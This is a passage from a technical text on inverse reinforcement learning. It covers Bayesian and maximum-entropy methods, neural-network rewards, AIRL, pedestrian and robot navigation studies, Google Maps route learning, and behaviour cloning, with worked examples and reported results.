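The maximum-entropy method did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. In predicting a single route, it beat the Boltzmann model by only about one percentage point of distance, but if the logarithms are natural, it gave the real route almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann model did. The test trips came from the same city and probably the same drivers as the training trips, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer.

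The features mattered more than the choice between these models. In later work, Ziebart and colleagues added features for the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, and the scores rose to 82.6% of distance and 61.0% of routes. The fastest route scored almost the same as before, at 72.5% and 44.0%.

A distribution over paths can also help infer an unrecorded destination. By Bayes' rule, a destination becomes more likely if the path so far would be a good start towards it. In the walking example, each extra metre divides a path's probability by about 4.2. Suppose a walker is initially equally likely to be heading for either of two exits, and the path so far is direct for one but a two-metre detour for the other. The odds are then roughly 17 to 1 in favour of the first. Ziebart and other colleagues applied this approach to pedestrians in 2009, and Kretzschmar and colleagues used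 maximum entropy to model several people's paths together.

### A distribution over rewards

Maximum-entropy IRL gives a distribution over paths but only one set of reward weights. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir argue that the data rarely justify a single answer. They describe a small MDP in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state that leads at random to itself or to one of two others. The reward could be in any of the three states.

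Their method starts with a prior p(R), a distribution that expresses what the observer believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. The demonstrations D then update it:

p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) × p(R)

The likelihood p(D | R) is the product of the probabilities that the Boltzmann model assigns to the recorded actions. Combining it with a prior over reward functions gives the posterior, which measures how plausible each reward function is given the demonstrations.

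The prior can encode knowledge about the task. If most states probably have no reward, a prior that peaks at zero is suitable. For tasks with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours very high or very low rewards. They also prove that Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case of their method. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the program returns the most probable reward under a prior that peaks at zero, and its penalty on large rewards acts as that prior.

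There is usually no formula for the posterior, so the PolicyWalk algorithm draws samples from it. It starts with a random reward and, at each step, proposes a small change to the current one. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new reward with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. After many steps, the rewards it visits are approximately samples from the posterior. Evaluating a proposal requires the optimal policy for that reward, but a small change often leaves the policy the same, so PolicyWalk recomputes it only when some other action becomes better.

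Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrators that were good but not optimal. One was a learning agent that they stopped early, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered both rewards and policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states improved the results further.

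### What the spread is good for

In the three-path example, a flat prior on the weights gives a posterior with about a 95% chance that the ratio, estimated at 1.64, lies between 1.4 and 1.9. If a barrier would add 1.8 metres to a walk but avoid one close pass, there is only about a 10% chance that the walkers would think it worthwhile. With 10,000 walkers in the same proportions, the range would shrink to between 1.62 and 1.66. These figures assume that the model is correct, so they cover the uncertainty from a small sample but not the chance that people choose in some other way.

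A prior also helps when the data are too uniform. If all 100 walkers took path B, larger weights would always fit better, provided their ratio stayed between 1 and 2, so there would be no best estimate. A prior that favours moderate weights gives a proper posterior, whose spread shows that the ratio remains uncertain. For Abbeel and Ng's driver who never left the middle lane, a posterior would likewise show wide uncertainty about the other two lanes.

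A robot still has to act on one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the posterior's average reward. This holds because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its value under the average reward equals its average value over the posterior. But a policy that is best on average can do very badly under some plausible rewards, so a cautious designer might prefer one that does reasonably well under nearly all of them.

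### Making Bayesian methods affordable

Sampling becomes too slow in large problems, mainly because each new reward may require solving the forward problem again. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by inferring the optimal Q-function first. Rearranging Bellman's equation gives the reward in a single step:

R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)

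Computing R from Q⋆ takes one subtraction, while computing Q⋆ from R requires solving the whole MDP. The Boltzmann likelihood also depends only on Q⋆, so the QVIRL method never has to solve the MDP during inference.

QVIRL also replaces sampling with variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a distribution from a simple family until it is close to the posterior. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each Q-value, and parameters that determine how the Q-values vary together. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions likely while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The family is Gaussian, but the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues use a standard approximation for the maximum.

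They first tested the method on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, each with only five demonstrations of five steps. They used long sampling runs to obtain a reference posterior. They also compared QVIRL with AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps a single estimate of the Q-function.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return of learned policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
|---|---|---|
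| Sampling | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals come very close to this, while AVRIL's contain the true value far less often. QVIRL is weaker in unlikely cases with bad outcomes. When Bajgar and colleagues used it to choose the policy with the best average return in the worst 10% of cases, that average rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well below the 62.1 that sampling achieved.

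QVIRL also works on problems far too large for earlier Bayesian methods. With 20 demonstrations per Atari game and only screen pixels as input, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method without a posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, and behaviour cloning scored 19.1 and 597. QVIRL predicted the demonstrators' held-out actions much better than either, so its main gain was better-calibrated uncertainty.

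This uncertainty can guide the collection of new data. In a simulated lunar-landing task, Bajgar and colleagues let the program choose the situations in which it would see the next demonstration, and it learned substantially faster than with randomly chosen situations. For pedestrians, this might mean filming a place where avoiding a close pass adds 1.6 metres to the route, near the fitted ratio, instead of another empty square. In the grids and the Atari games, though, the demonstrators were programs designed to follow the Boltzmann model, and real pedestrians may not follow it as closely.

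## Learning the reward with a neural network

A weighted sum of features cannot represent a preference that depends on how the features combine. Suppose walkers barely mind having one person close beside them but strongly dislike being squeezed between two. One feature records whether someone is close on the left, and another records the same for the right. If one neighbour on either side is worth −1, a weighted sum must give −2 for two neighbours, even if −10 would fit the recordings better. A designer can fix this case by adding a feature for having neighbours on both sides. But if the area around a walker is divided into ten parts, each either occupied or empty, there are 1,024 combinations to consider.

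A neural network can build the combinations from simpler features. It passes them through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in a common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. One such unit is enough for the squeezed walker:

reward = −x₁ − x₂ − 8 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last term is zero unless both sides are occupied, in which case the reward is −10. Training sets numbers such as the 8, so the designer only has to choose the inputs and the size of the network.

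### Passing the difference in visits back

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the maximum-entropy method needs only a small change to train a network. Write θ for the network's weights, r(s) for the reward it gives to state s, and L for the log probability of the demonstrations. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (observed visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

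The bracketed term is the error signal for each state. In the three-path example, if every path starts with the same reward, the model expects 33.3 of the 100 walkers on each, so the signals are −13.3 for A, +16.7 for B and −3.3 for C. Training therefore raises the reward of states like those on B and lowers the reward of the others, mostly those on A. The second factor is how much each weight affects the reward, which software computes by backpropagation, working from the last layer to the first.

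Each round of training otherwise follows the earlier maximum-entropy algorithm. The network computes a reward from each state's features, that algorithm's backward and forward passes then give the expected visits, and backpropagation uses the error signals to adjust the network's weights.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂r(s)/∂θ is the list of features, and the formula becomes the earlier one, observed feature averages minus predicted ones. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for any reward that is differentiable in its parameters. With a network, however, the search can get stuck at a local peak, so two training runs may produce different rewards from the same demonstrations.

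Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial maps, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In the harder test, every cell was blue or red, and the reward depended on the number of blue cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. It was positive for exactly four, negative for exactly five and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine cells' colours cannot represent this reward, so the linear maximum-entropy method failed. The network recovered the reward accurately and also did well on new maps. A method based on Gaussian processes gave inaccurate rewards for colour patterns it had not encountered, but it needed fewer demonstrations than the network on an easier benchmark, where the reward depended on distances to coloured objects.

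The network can also learn some of the features that people would otherwise design by hand. Wulfmeier and colleagues added convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole map, so that the network could learn spatial features from the raw positions of objects. The network then needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. *Watch This* (2016) uses larger convolutional networks to extend the approach to path planning in cities.

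### Pedestrians in a shopping centre

Fahad and colleagues applied this algorithm to the ATC recordings from Osaka, using a grid with moves in eight directions. Their main input is a social affinity map, which divides the area around the walker into ten bins. Two circles, with suggested radii of 3 and 5 metres, separate near neighbours from far ones. The inner circle has four bins, and the ring around it has six because its left and right areas are each split in two.

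For each bin, one feature records whether anyone is in it, and six more record the neighbours' average direction and speed in coarse categories. Three density features, one feature for the distance to the goal and one constant bring the total to 75. The network has two hidden layers, of 4,096 and 2,048 units, so it has about 8.7 million weights.

Fahad and colleagues trained the network on 10 million single steps, shuffled so that consecutive examples rarely came from the same walker. Training took about 20 hours on a workstation with two graphics cards. Because the crowd keeps moving, they solved the decision problem again after every step.

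The trained model predicted 96.6% of single moves correctly, but small errors add up over a walk, so whole paths are a better test. Across 1,500 complete paths with an average length of 16.3 metres, the average error was 0.40 metres and the final error was 0.81 metres. Where the walker changed direction, the average error was 0.41 metres.

To compare their method with others, the researchers cut the paths to 4.8 seconds and used results that Alahi and colleagues had published for several methods on five other datasets.

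| Error over 4.8 seconds (m) | Fahad and colleagues, on ATC | Best rival result on any one dataset | Best rival average across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Final | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Average where the path bends | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Fahad and colleagues say these numbers cannot be used to tell which method is better, because the datasets differ. Their model also received each walker's final position and number of steps, which models do not get in the standard test. A straight line to the known endpoint would have been a useful baseline, since most recorded paths are nearly straight, but they did not report one.

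They also looked at individual encounters. In one, a group of four splits into two pairs to let two people through, then rejoins. The simulated paths reproduce this, although nobody programmed group behaviour into the model. This is encouraging, but the known endpoints probably helped, because four walkers whose goals lie close together will end up together again even if they aren't trying to walk as a group.

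The choice of bins also limits the rewards the network can represent, however many weights it has. With an inner radius of 3 metres, a stranger half a metre ahead and one 2.5 metres ahead fall in the same bin, so the network cannot penalise the closer pass more heavily.

Some recent work on pedestrians uses the name IRL without learning a reward. Sukup and colleagues set the reward in advance, as a function of the squared distance between the predicted and recorded paths. Training an existing prediction network with this reward and a reinforcement learning algorithm reduced its average ADE from 0.58 to 0.55 metres. A supervised version that predicted one step at a time did equally well. Such a reward can only be computed where the actual path has been recorded.

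### Estimating the total from samples

Solving the decision problem in every round is feasible on a small grid but not for a robot arm or a walker with continuous speed. The difficulty is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, which the maximum-entropy model needs to turn rewards into probabilities. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from M sampled paths:

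Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(yⱼ)) / q(yⱼ)

Here q(yⱼ) is the probability that the sampler picks path yⱼ. Dividing by it corrects for the sampler picking some paths more often than others.

The fitted three-path example shows why the sampler matters. Relative to path B, the values of exp(reward) for A, B and C are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6, so Z is 2.0. If the sampler picks each path a third of the time, single samples give estimates of 1.2, 3.0 and 1.8, which are right only on average. If it uses the model's own probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, every sample gives exactly 2.0. If it picks A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, nearly every sample gives 0.41, and the rest give 100 or 60.

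The best sampler is therefore a policy that already follows the reward, but the reward is unknown at the start. Finn and colleagues improve the policy and the reward together. In each round, the robot tries out its current policy, the method updates the reward using all the samples so far, and the policy then improves a little under the new reward. No round requires fully optimizing the policy, and the researchers don't need to know the dynamics because the samples come from the robot itself.

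They tested the method on a real robot arm, after guiding it by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. It learned to place a dish in a rack with a 100% success rate, where an earlier sampling method scored 0%. A cost function that the researchers had written by hand for this task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Pouring almonds into a cup was harder:

| What the robot used for pouring | Success rate |
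|---|---|
| Policy learned together with a network reward | 84.7% |
| New policy trained afterwards on the learned network reward | 34% |
| Policy learned together with a linear reward | 0% |

The first and last rows show that the network was necessary. The middle row is more troubling for IRL, because reusing a reward is one of the main reasons to infer it. Finn and colleagues explain that, for complex skills, the learned reward tends to account for the demonstrations only locally. They suggest that users can keep the policy and discard the reward. This is reasonable for pouring almonds, but it gives up IRL's advantage over copying the demonstrations.

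### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn a reward that survives a change of environment. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a step came from a demonstration or from the policy. The discriminator has a special form:

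D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

The policy then receives the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a | s). The second term, averaged over the policy's own actions, is the entropy bonus from the maximum-causal-entropy model, so the policy is trained on that model's usual objective with f as the reward. When training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method, reaches the same result, but its discriminator has no separate f from which to recover a reward.

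At that point f equals ln π(a | s), which is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than the soft value of the state. The advantage is a poor reward to reuse, because it depends on where each action leads in the original environment. If a door to the left was the quickest way out, going left has a high advantage, even after someone locks the door. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

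f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward term g depends only on the present state. The shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), covers the benefit of moving to a better position. At the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant, so one can keep g and throw h away. Fu and colleagues prove this under several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
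- Every action has a certain outcome. With random outcomes, f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.
- The demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, and training reaches the optimum.

A chessboard illustrates the condition on links. A walker who must move one square up, down, left or right at every step alternates between white and black. Adding a bonus to every white square does not change their behaviour, so no demonstrations can rule the bonus out. But if the walker can stand still in a new environment, the false bonus will keep them on white squares. Demonstrations that include standing still or moving diagonally prevent this, because the walker can then reach both colours from a white square in one step.

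The unknown constant has no effect if all episodes have the same length. But if a walk ends when it reaches the goal, a large enough positive constant makes it worthwhile to wander and never get there.

In simulation, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" to run and then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the original ant scored −59 and did not move forward. In a maze where a wall moved between training and testing, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal.

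Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, perhaps because the task's true reward depends partly on actions. A pedestrian model has a similar problem if people dislike sudden turns. A reward based only on position cannot capture that dislike, so the researcher would need to add the walker's recent motion to the state.

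### Learning from positions alone

Pedestrian recordings lack the actions that AIRL's discriminator uses. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) identifies learning from states without actions as one of the most significant recent trends in imitation learning. Baghi and Dudek built such a method for walking. They combined Fu and colleagues' objective and a state-only reward with their own approximation, which replaces the unknown action probabilities with a constant.

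Baghi and Dudek's method, ReplayIRL, also needs less simulation. Many reinforcement learning programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse to improve the policy. ReplayIRL also uses this buffer to update the reward, so the update requires no new simulated walking. Each update compares 16 recorded human paths with a sample made up of those same paths and 16 from the buffer. When the policy trains on an old step, the program recalculates that step's reward with the latest reward function.

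They trained the method on one UCY campus recording and tested it on another and on the Zara street. The features describe the risk of collision with nearby people and the direction of the goal. They mainly compared it with an earlier deep maximum-entropy method that has to generate new paths for every reward update.

| | ReplayIRL | Earlier deep method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated steps to match the human features | about 100,000 | only starting to converge at 10 million |
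| Training time | 7.2 hours | 28.4 hours |

At 0.04 seconds per step, 100,000 steps take a little over an hour of walking, while 10 million take more than four and a half days. That difference would matter a lot if training used a real robot. ReplayIRL also stayed closer to the real pedestrians' positions over the first ten seconds, reached the goal without a collision more often, and entered other people's space less.

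A third simulated walker, trained on a hand-written reward, did worst. It did not learn to avoid collisions, and it intruded on people's space more than real pedestrians do. But its reward penalised closeness only within 40 cm, while the test counted anything within 1.2 metres as an intrusion. This makes the result weak evidence against hand-written rewards in general.

### Reward maps from images

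In January 2025, Kathuria and colleagues described a system that learns when to give way at a narrow doorway. Its network receives a top-down colour image of the scene, the past paths of the robot and one person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It outputs a reward for each cell in a 3,600-cell grid. The program uses these rewards to plan ten cells ahead, about a metre, and repeats the process every 0.2 seconds. A conventional collision-avoidance program called ORCA then steers the robot along the plan.

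The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, which left much of the room unvisited, so they created more by starting the robot at six random points near each original start. These extra paths made the reward map patchy, with small peaks where the robot could get stuck. The researchers therefore penalised differences in reward between neighbouring cells. The penalty shrinks when the difference is very large, which preserves sharp edges such as walls.

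In simulation, they ran 13 new combinations of starts and goals five times each, in the same room.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Network reward with extra paths and smoothing | about 92% |
| Network reward without them | about 82% |
| ORCA with a rule to back off when stuck | about 82% |

Without the back-off rule, ORCA got stuck in every case that required one side to give way. With the rule, the robot took about 30 seconds longer than with the learned rewards, and the person took about 20 seconds longer. The advantage of smoothing is only six or seven runs out of 65, all in one room and with a simulated person who never gives way. It is too early to say how the robot would behave at a different doorway.

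### Unreadable weights and unvisited states

Kim and Pineau could read their wheelchair's twelve weights and see that the ones for speed were zero, but nobody can inspect a network's 8.7 million weights that way. An architect could still add a close pass to a path and check how many extra metres change the network's reward by the same amount. But the answer would vary between situations, because the network can represent combinations of features. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) rejects learned methods partly because their behaviour is hard to predict or guarantee.

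Some designers still write the social part of the reward by hand. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) surround each person with a smooth penalty based on studies of personal space. A designer can read this penalty, and it consistently improved social measures in simulation. However, *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reports that adding a graded personal-space reward reduced performance to 85.0% and led to more collisions with pedestrians.

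States that nobody visited are a more serious problem. If neither the demonstrators nor the current policy ever enters a state, both visit counts are zero, and so is the error signal. The network's reward for that state then depends entirely on weights fitted to other states. A weighted sum also extrapolates, but the designer can work out how in advance, since doubling the number of neighbours doubles the penalty. A network's reward for an unusually dense crowd could be almost anything, and a good fit to the recordings would not reveal the error. A planner makes this worse because it searches for high rewards, including those that are mistakenly high.

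Smoothing, as at the doorway, replaces missing evidence with the assumption that nearby cells have similar rewards. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how uncertain the reward is. Its off-road driving system learns a cost for each 40 cm cell around the vehicle by comparing how often the expert's path and the planner's path visit it. The system predicts a range of possible costs for each cell, so the planner can avoid ground that might be much worse than it looks. On a real vehicle, avoiding such ground and filling in hidden parts of the map together cut navigation errors by 80% and made driving 5% faster. A robot in a station could also avoid situations where its reward is uncertain. However, the system learns its uncertainty estimates from recorded driving, so they may be least reliable on ground unlike any in the recordings.

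## Deriving a policy from the reward, or learning one directly

Using a recovered reward to predict people's behaviour in a new place, or to steer a robot, requires computing a policy from it. In the walking example, suppose a new group stands somewhere nobody has filmed. Pedestrians can walk straight past it, which takes 10 metres and 3 close passes, or go round it, which takes 14 metres and none. The weights fitted to the 100 walkers, 1.427 per metre and 2.343 per close pass, give each path a reward.

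| Path | Reward | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −(14.27 + 7.03) = −21.30 | 21% |
| Detour | −19.98 | 79% |

The detour is better by 1.32 units, so the model predicts that it is exp(1.32) ≈ 3.75 times as likely. This forecast could not be calculated from the recorded shares for paths A, B and C, because none of those paths exists here.

The forecast is rough. With only 100 walkers, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 58% to 91%. Nobody in the recordings made more than two close passes, so the forecast also depends on assuming that a third is exactly as unpleasant as the others.

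An architect would use the 79% directly, but a robot that maximises the same reward would take the detour every time, because acting well doesn't require reproducing the variation in people's behaviour.

### Three ways to plan

The new scene involves a single choice, so computing the policy takes one line of arithmetic. For a longer walk on a small grid, a program can apply Bellman's equation to every cell repeatedly until the values settle. Each round multiplies the error by γ, so a thousandfold reduction takes 66 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 687 with γ = 0.99. On a deterministic grid of 3,600 cells with five moves, 687 rounds take about 12 million operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

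The number of states grows quickly with finer grids and extra variables. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives it as proportional to 1/hᵈ, where h is the grid spacing and d is the number of variables. Halving the spacing multiplies the work per round by 4 if the state is a two-dimensional position, and by 16 if it also includes velocity.

When there are too many states to list, a program can use reinforcement learning in a simulator. It tries out a policy, scores each step with the learned reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The program learns only about the states it reaches, so it must spend time exploring.

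A robot in a real crowd has a further problem, because the crowd changes while the robot walks. It can plan H steps ahead, carry out the first step or two, look again and make a new plan, as the doorway robot of Kathuria and colleagues does. Each plan maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + V̂(s_H)

where V̂ is a rough estimate of the reward still to come, such as the penalty for the straight-line distance to the goal. A poor estimate can ruin the plan. If the robot in the new scene looks only two metres ahead and uses straight-line distance beyond that, the start of the detour looks like wasted walking. It therefore sets off on the direct path and discovers the close passes when it is nearly among the group.

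### Planning inside the learning loop

Most IRL algorithms plan while they are still learning the reward, because each reward update requires a policy that follows the current reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the usual algorithm as alternating between reward updates and policy updates until both converge.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe this loop as a game between a policy π and a reward f:

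min_π max_f [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ]

Here J is the expected total reward and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. One player looks for a reward under which the demonstrator clearly outperforms the current policy, and the other changes the policy to close the gap. If there is no gap under any reward in the allowed set, the policy does as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, provided the true reward is in the set.

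The computation can be slow even on toy problems. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a maximum-likelihood IRL method took an average of 510 seconds per reward update on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart. That is about 170 updates a day.

In theory, the learner can need far more interactions. Swamy and colleagues prove that for some problems the number grows like |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of available moves and T is the number of steps. This happens when only one long sequence of moves earns any reward, because the learner may have to try nearly every sequence, or about 95 trillion with five moves and 20 steps. They point out that it is odd to turn the fairly easy task of imitating someone into a hard task that the program must solve repeatedly.

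Some problems have enough structure to avoid the loop. For linear systems, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces it with one regression and one convex optimisation problem. Walking through a crowd is not linear, so researchers who model pedestrians need other ways to reduce computation.

### Starting the learner from demonstrated states

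The demonstrations already show which states a good policy visits, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner at random points along the recorded paths instead of always at the beginning. One version of their method learns the last step first, starting from demonstrated states near the end, then learns the step before that, and so on, keeping the later steps fixed. At each stage the learner only has to find one good action, not a whole sequence. The number of interactions needed per stage grows like T³|A|² (200,000 in the example above) times a factor that depends on the accuracy required.

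However, a learner that always starts from the good states in demonstrations may never practise getting out of bad ones, and in the worst case its shortfall grows with T² instead of T. Swamy and colleagues' method, FILTER, therefore starts some runs from demonstrated states and others from the task's ordinary starting states. Given 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER found strong policies much faster than a standard method on four of five simulated tasks. An even mix worked best for running tasks, while starting only from demonstrated states worked best in mazes, where exploring is harder.

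The later *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Swamy and colleagues' strongest maze scores also relied on adding the demonstrators' actions to the learner's training data, which they did not explicitly mention in their paper. Without those actions, FILTER scored zero in a large maze. Mixing the demonstrators' data with the learner's is the central idea of the 2024 paper. Its best method also learns a model of the dynamics and restarts the learner inside that model, so it doesn't need to reset the real environment. This method did better than behaviour cloning in the large maze.

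Restarts are easy in a simulator built from recordings of pedestrians. A program can rewind a UCY scene to any second, which is impossible with a crowd in a real station, and put the learner where a real person stood. However, the recorded people will not react to the learner.

Restarts also cause trouble if the robot cannot do what the person did. For example, a pedestrian might turn sideways to slip between two people. A wheeled robot that starts its practice in the middle of that gap learns how to continue from a place it can never reach. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, prove that adding starting states that good policies within the robot's abilities would visit helps in such cases. Recordings of the robot's own imperfect runs can supply these states, and the broader starts also worked better in their experiments on simulated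 control tasks.

### Routes for Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) addresses a much larger planning problem, a road network with 200 million states, one per road segment. The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 1.4 years.

They reduced the computation needed for planning in several ways. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. They merged road segments that have only one way onward and split up junctions with unusually many exits, which together made training 2.7 times faster. They also used Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding the best route to a destination, to give the maximum-entropy calculation a better starting point, which cut the time needed by 16%.

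Their new algorithm combines maximum-entropy planning with Dijkstra's algorithm. For the first H decisions, it allows for all the routes a driver might take. Beyond that, it assumes that the driver follows the single best route. The choice of H connects three of the older methods:

- H = 0 gives maximum-margin planning;
- H = 1 gives the Boltzmann model;
- unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy model.

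With H = 10, the algorithm was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may choose this way, weighing many alternatives nearby and approximating the rest of the trip.

The table shows how often the model's best route exactly matched the one people took in nine test cities. The learned rewards all use the new algorithm.

| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
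|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Network plus one parameter per road segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The worldwide driving model raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%. This gain of about seven percentage points is the 16% relative improvement reported in the paper. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, in the test cities only.

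Little of the gain came from the new algorithm, which beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The parameters for individual road segments mattered much more. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned from drivers' behaviour to cancel the penalty, a correction that helps only on that road. The rewards for one region also did worse in other regions, so the project is better evidence that rewards transfer to new destinations than that they transfer to new regions.

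Barnes and colleagues learned a reward rather than a policy because they needed to handle new destinations. A policy for reaching the airport doesn't help someone going to the station, so a table of policies would need an entry for every combination of segment, turn and destination. The reward for driving along a segment stays the same wherever the trip ends, so Google can compute it once, store it, and run a fast route search whenever someone asks for directions.

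### When the planner finds the errors

Suppose a robot chooses among routes that are equally good in reality, and that the learned reward of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, equivalent to 0.7 metres of walking at the fitted weights. The route with the highest learned reward is overrated by 1.5 units on average if the robot searches 10 routes and by 3.2 units if it searches 1,000, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate without finding a better route.

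Systematic errors are more dangerous because a planner can exploit them repeatedly. If a pass counts as close only within one metre, a robot can pass three people at 1.01 metres each without penalty. The recorded walkers had no reason to aim for that threshold, so the feature could describe their choices well and still be a bad one for a robot to optimise.

During training, each update lowers the reward of states that the current policy visits too often, which gives some protection against overrated states. These updates stop when training ends. In a new scene, the planner may find overrated states that no earlier policy visited, and there are no demonstrations to correct them. Finn and colleagues' results with a pouring robot fit this pattern, since a new policy trained on the finished reward did far worse than the policy learned alongside that reward.

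One safeguard is to penalise the policy for departing from a policy cloned from the recorded behaviour. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this has worked well on many problems but can average over different behaviours. For example, if half the pedestrians pass a group on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the group.

### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning avoids the planner by learning to predict the recorded action in each state. For a single choice, it can give the same result as IRL. Fitting the shares of paths A, B and C by logistic regression on length and close passes would give the same weights and the same 79%. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) note more generally, in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, that the Boltzmann model has the same form as logistic regression. The methods differ only when an action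 has later consequences, because cloning scores an action by its immediate features, while IRL scores it by its Q-value, which includes everything that follows.

Those consequences also cause cloning's best-known weakness. A small error takes the robot to a position slightly different from those in the recordings, where its next action is less reliable, which makes further errors more likely. Suppose a clone makes a mistake in 1% of steps and stays lost after the first one. On average, it is lost for about 2 steps out of 20, or 37 out of 100. If it always recovered at once, the averages would be 0.2 and 1.

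Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAgger. The robot acts on its own policy, an expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and the program retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. This is feasible when an operator steers the robot, but not when the demonstrations are recordings of strangers, such as people filmed in Osaka in 2012, because nobody can ask them what they would have done from a slightly different position.

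Swamy and colleagues give an example in which copying each action is a mistake even before any error occurs. An expert walks along the middle of three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. The learner sometimes slips down a row at the second step. A learner that only copies the expert stays in the middle, so a slip takes it to the bottom. A learner that practises the whole walk discovers that it slips and moves up a row first, so a slip only takes it back to the middle. For the same reason, a robot that steers less precisely than a person should probably pass people at a greater distance than a person would.

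Compounding errors are a worst case, though, and cloning often does very well. In the simulated running tasks, simple cloning matches the expert given enough demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues had to replace some of the learner's actions with random ones to make the tasks hard enough to separate the methods.

Cloning can also handle details that would make planning take too much computation. Ratliff and colleagues worked with a taxi model of 315,704 states. Including the driver's last five decisions, to reflect habits such as not doubling back, would have raised this to more than 23 million. They planned with the small model and added a cloned term for the recent history to each action's score. This reduced errors in predicting the next turn by about 18%.

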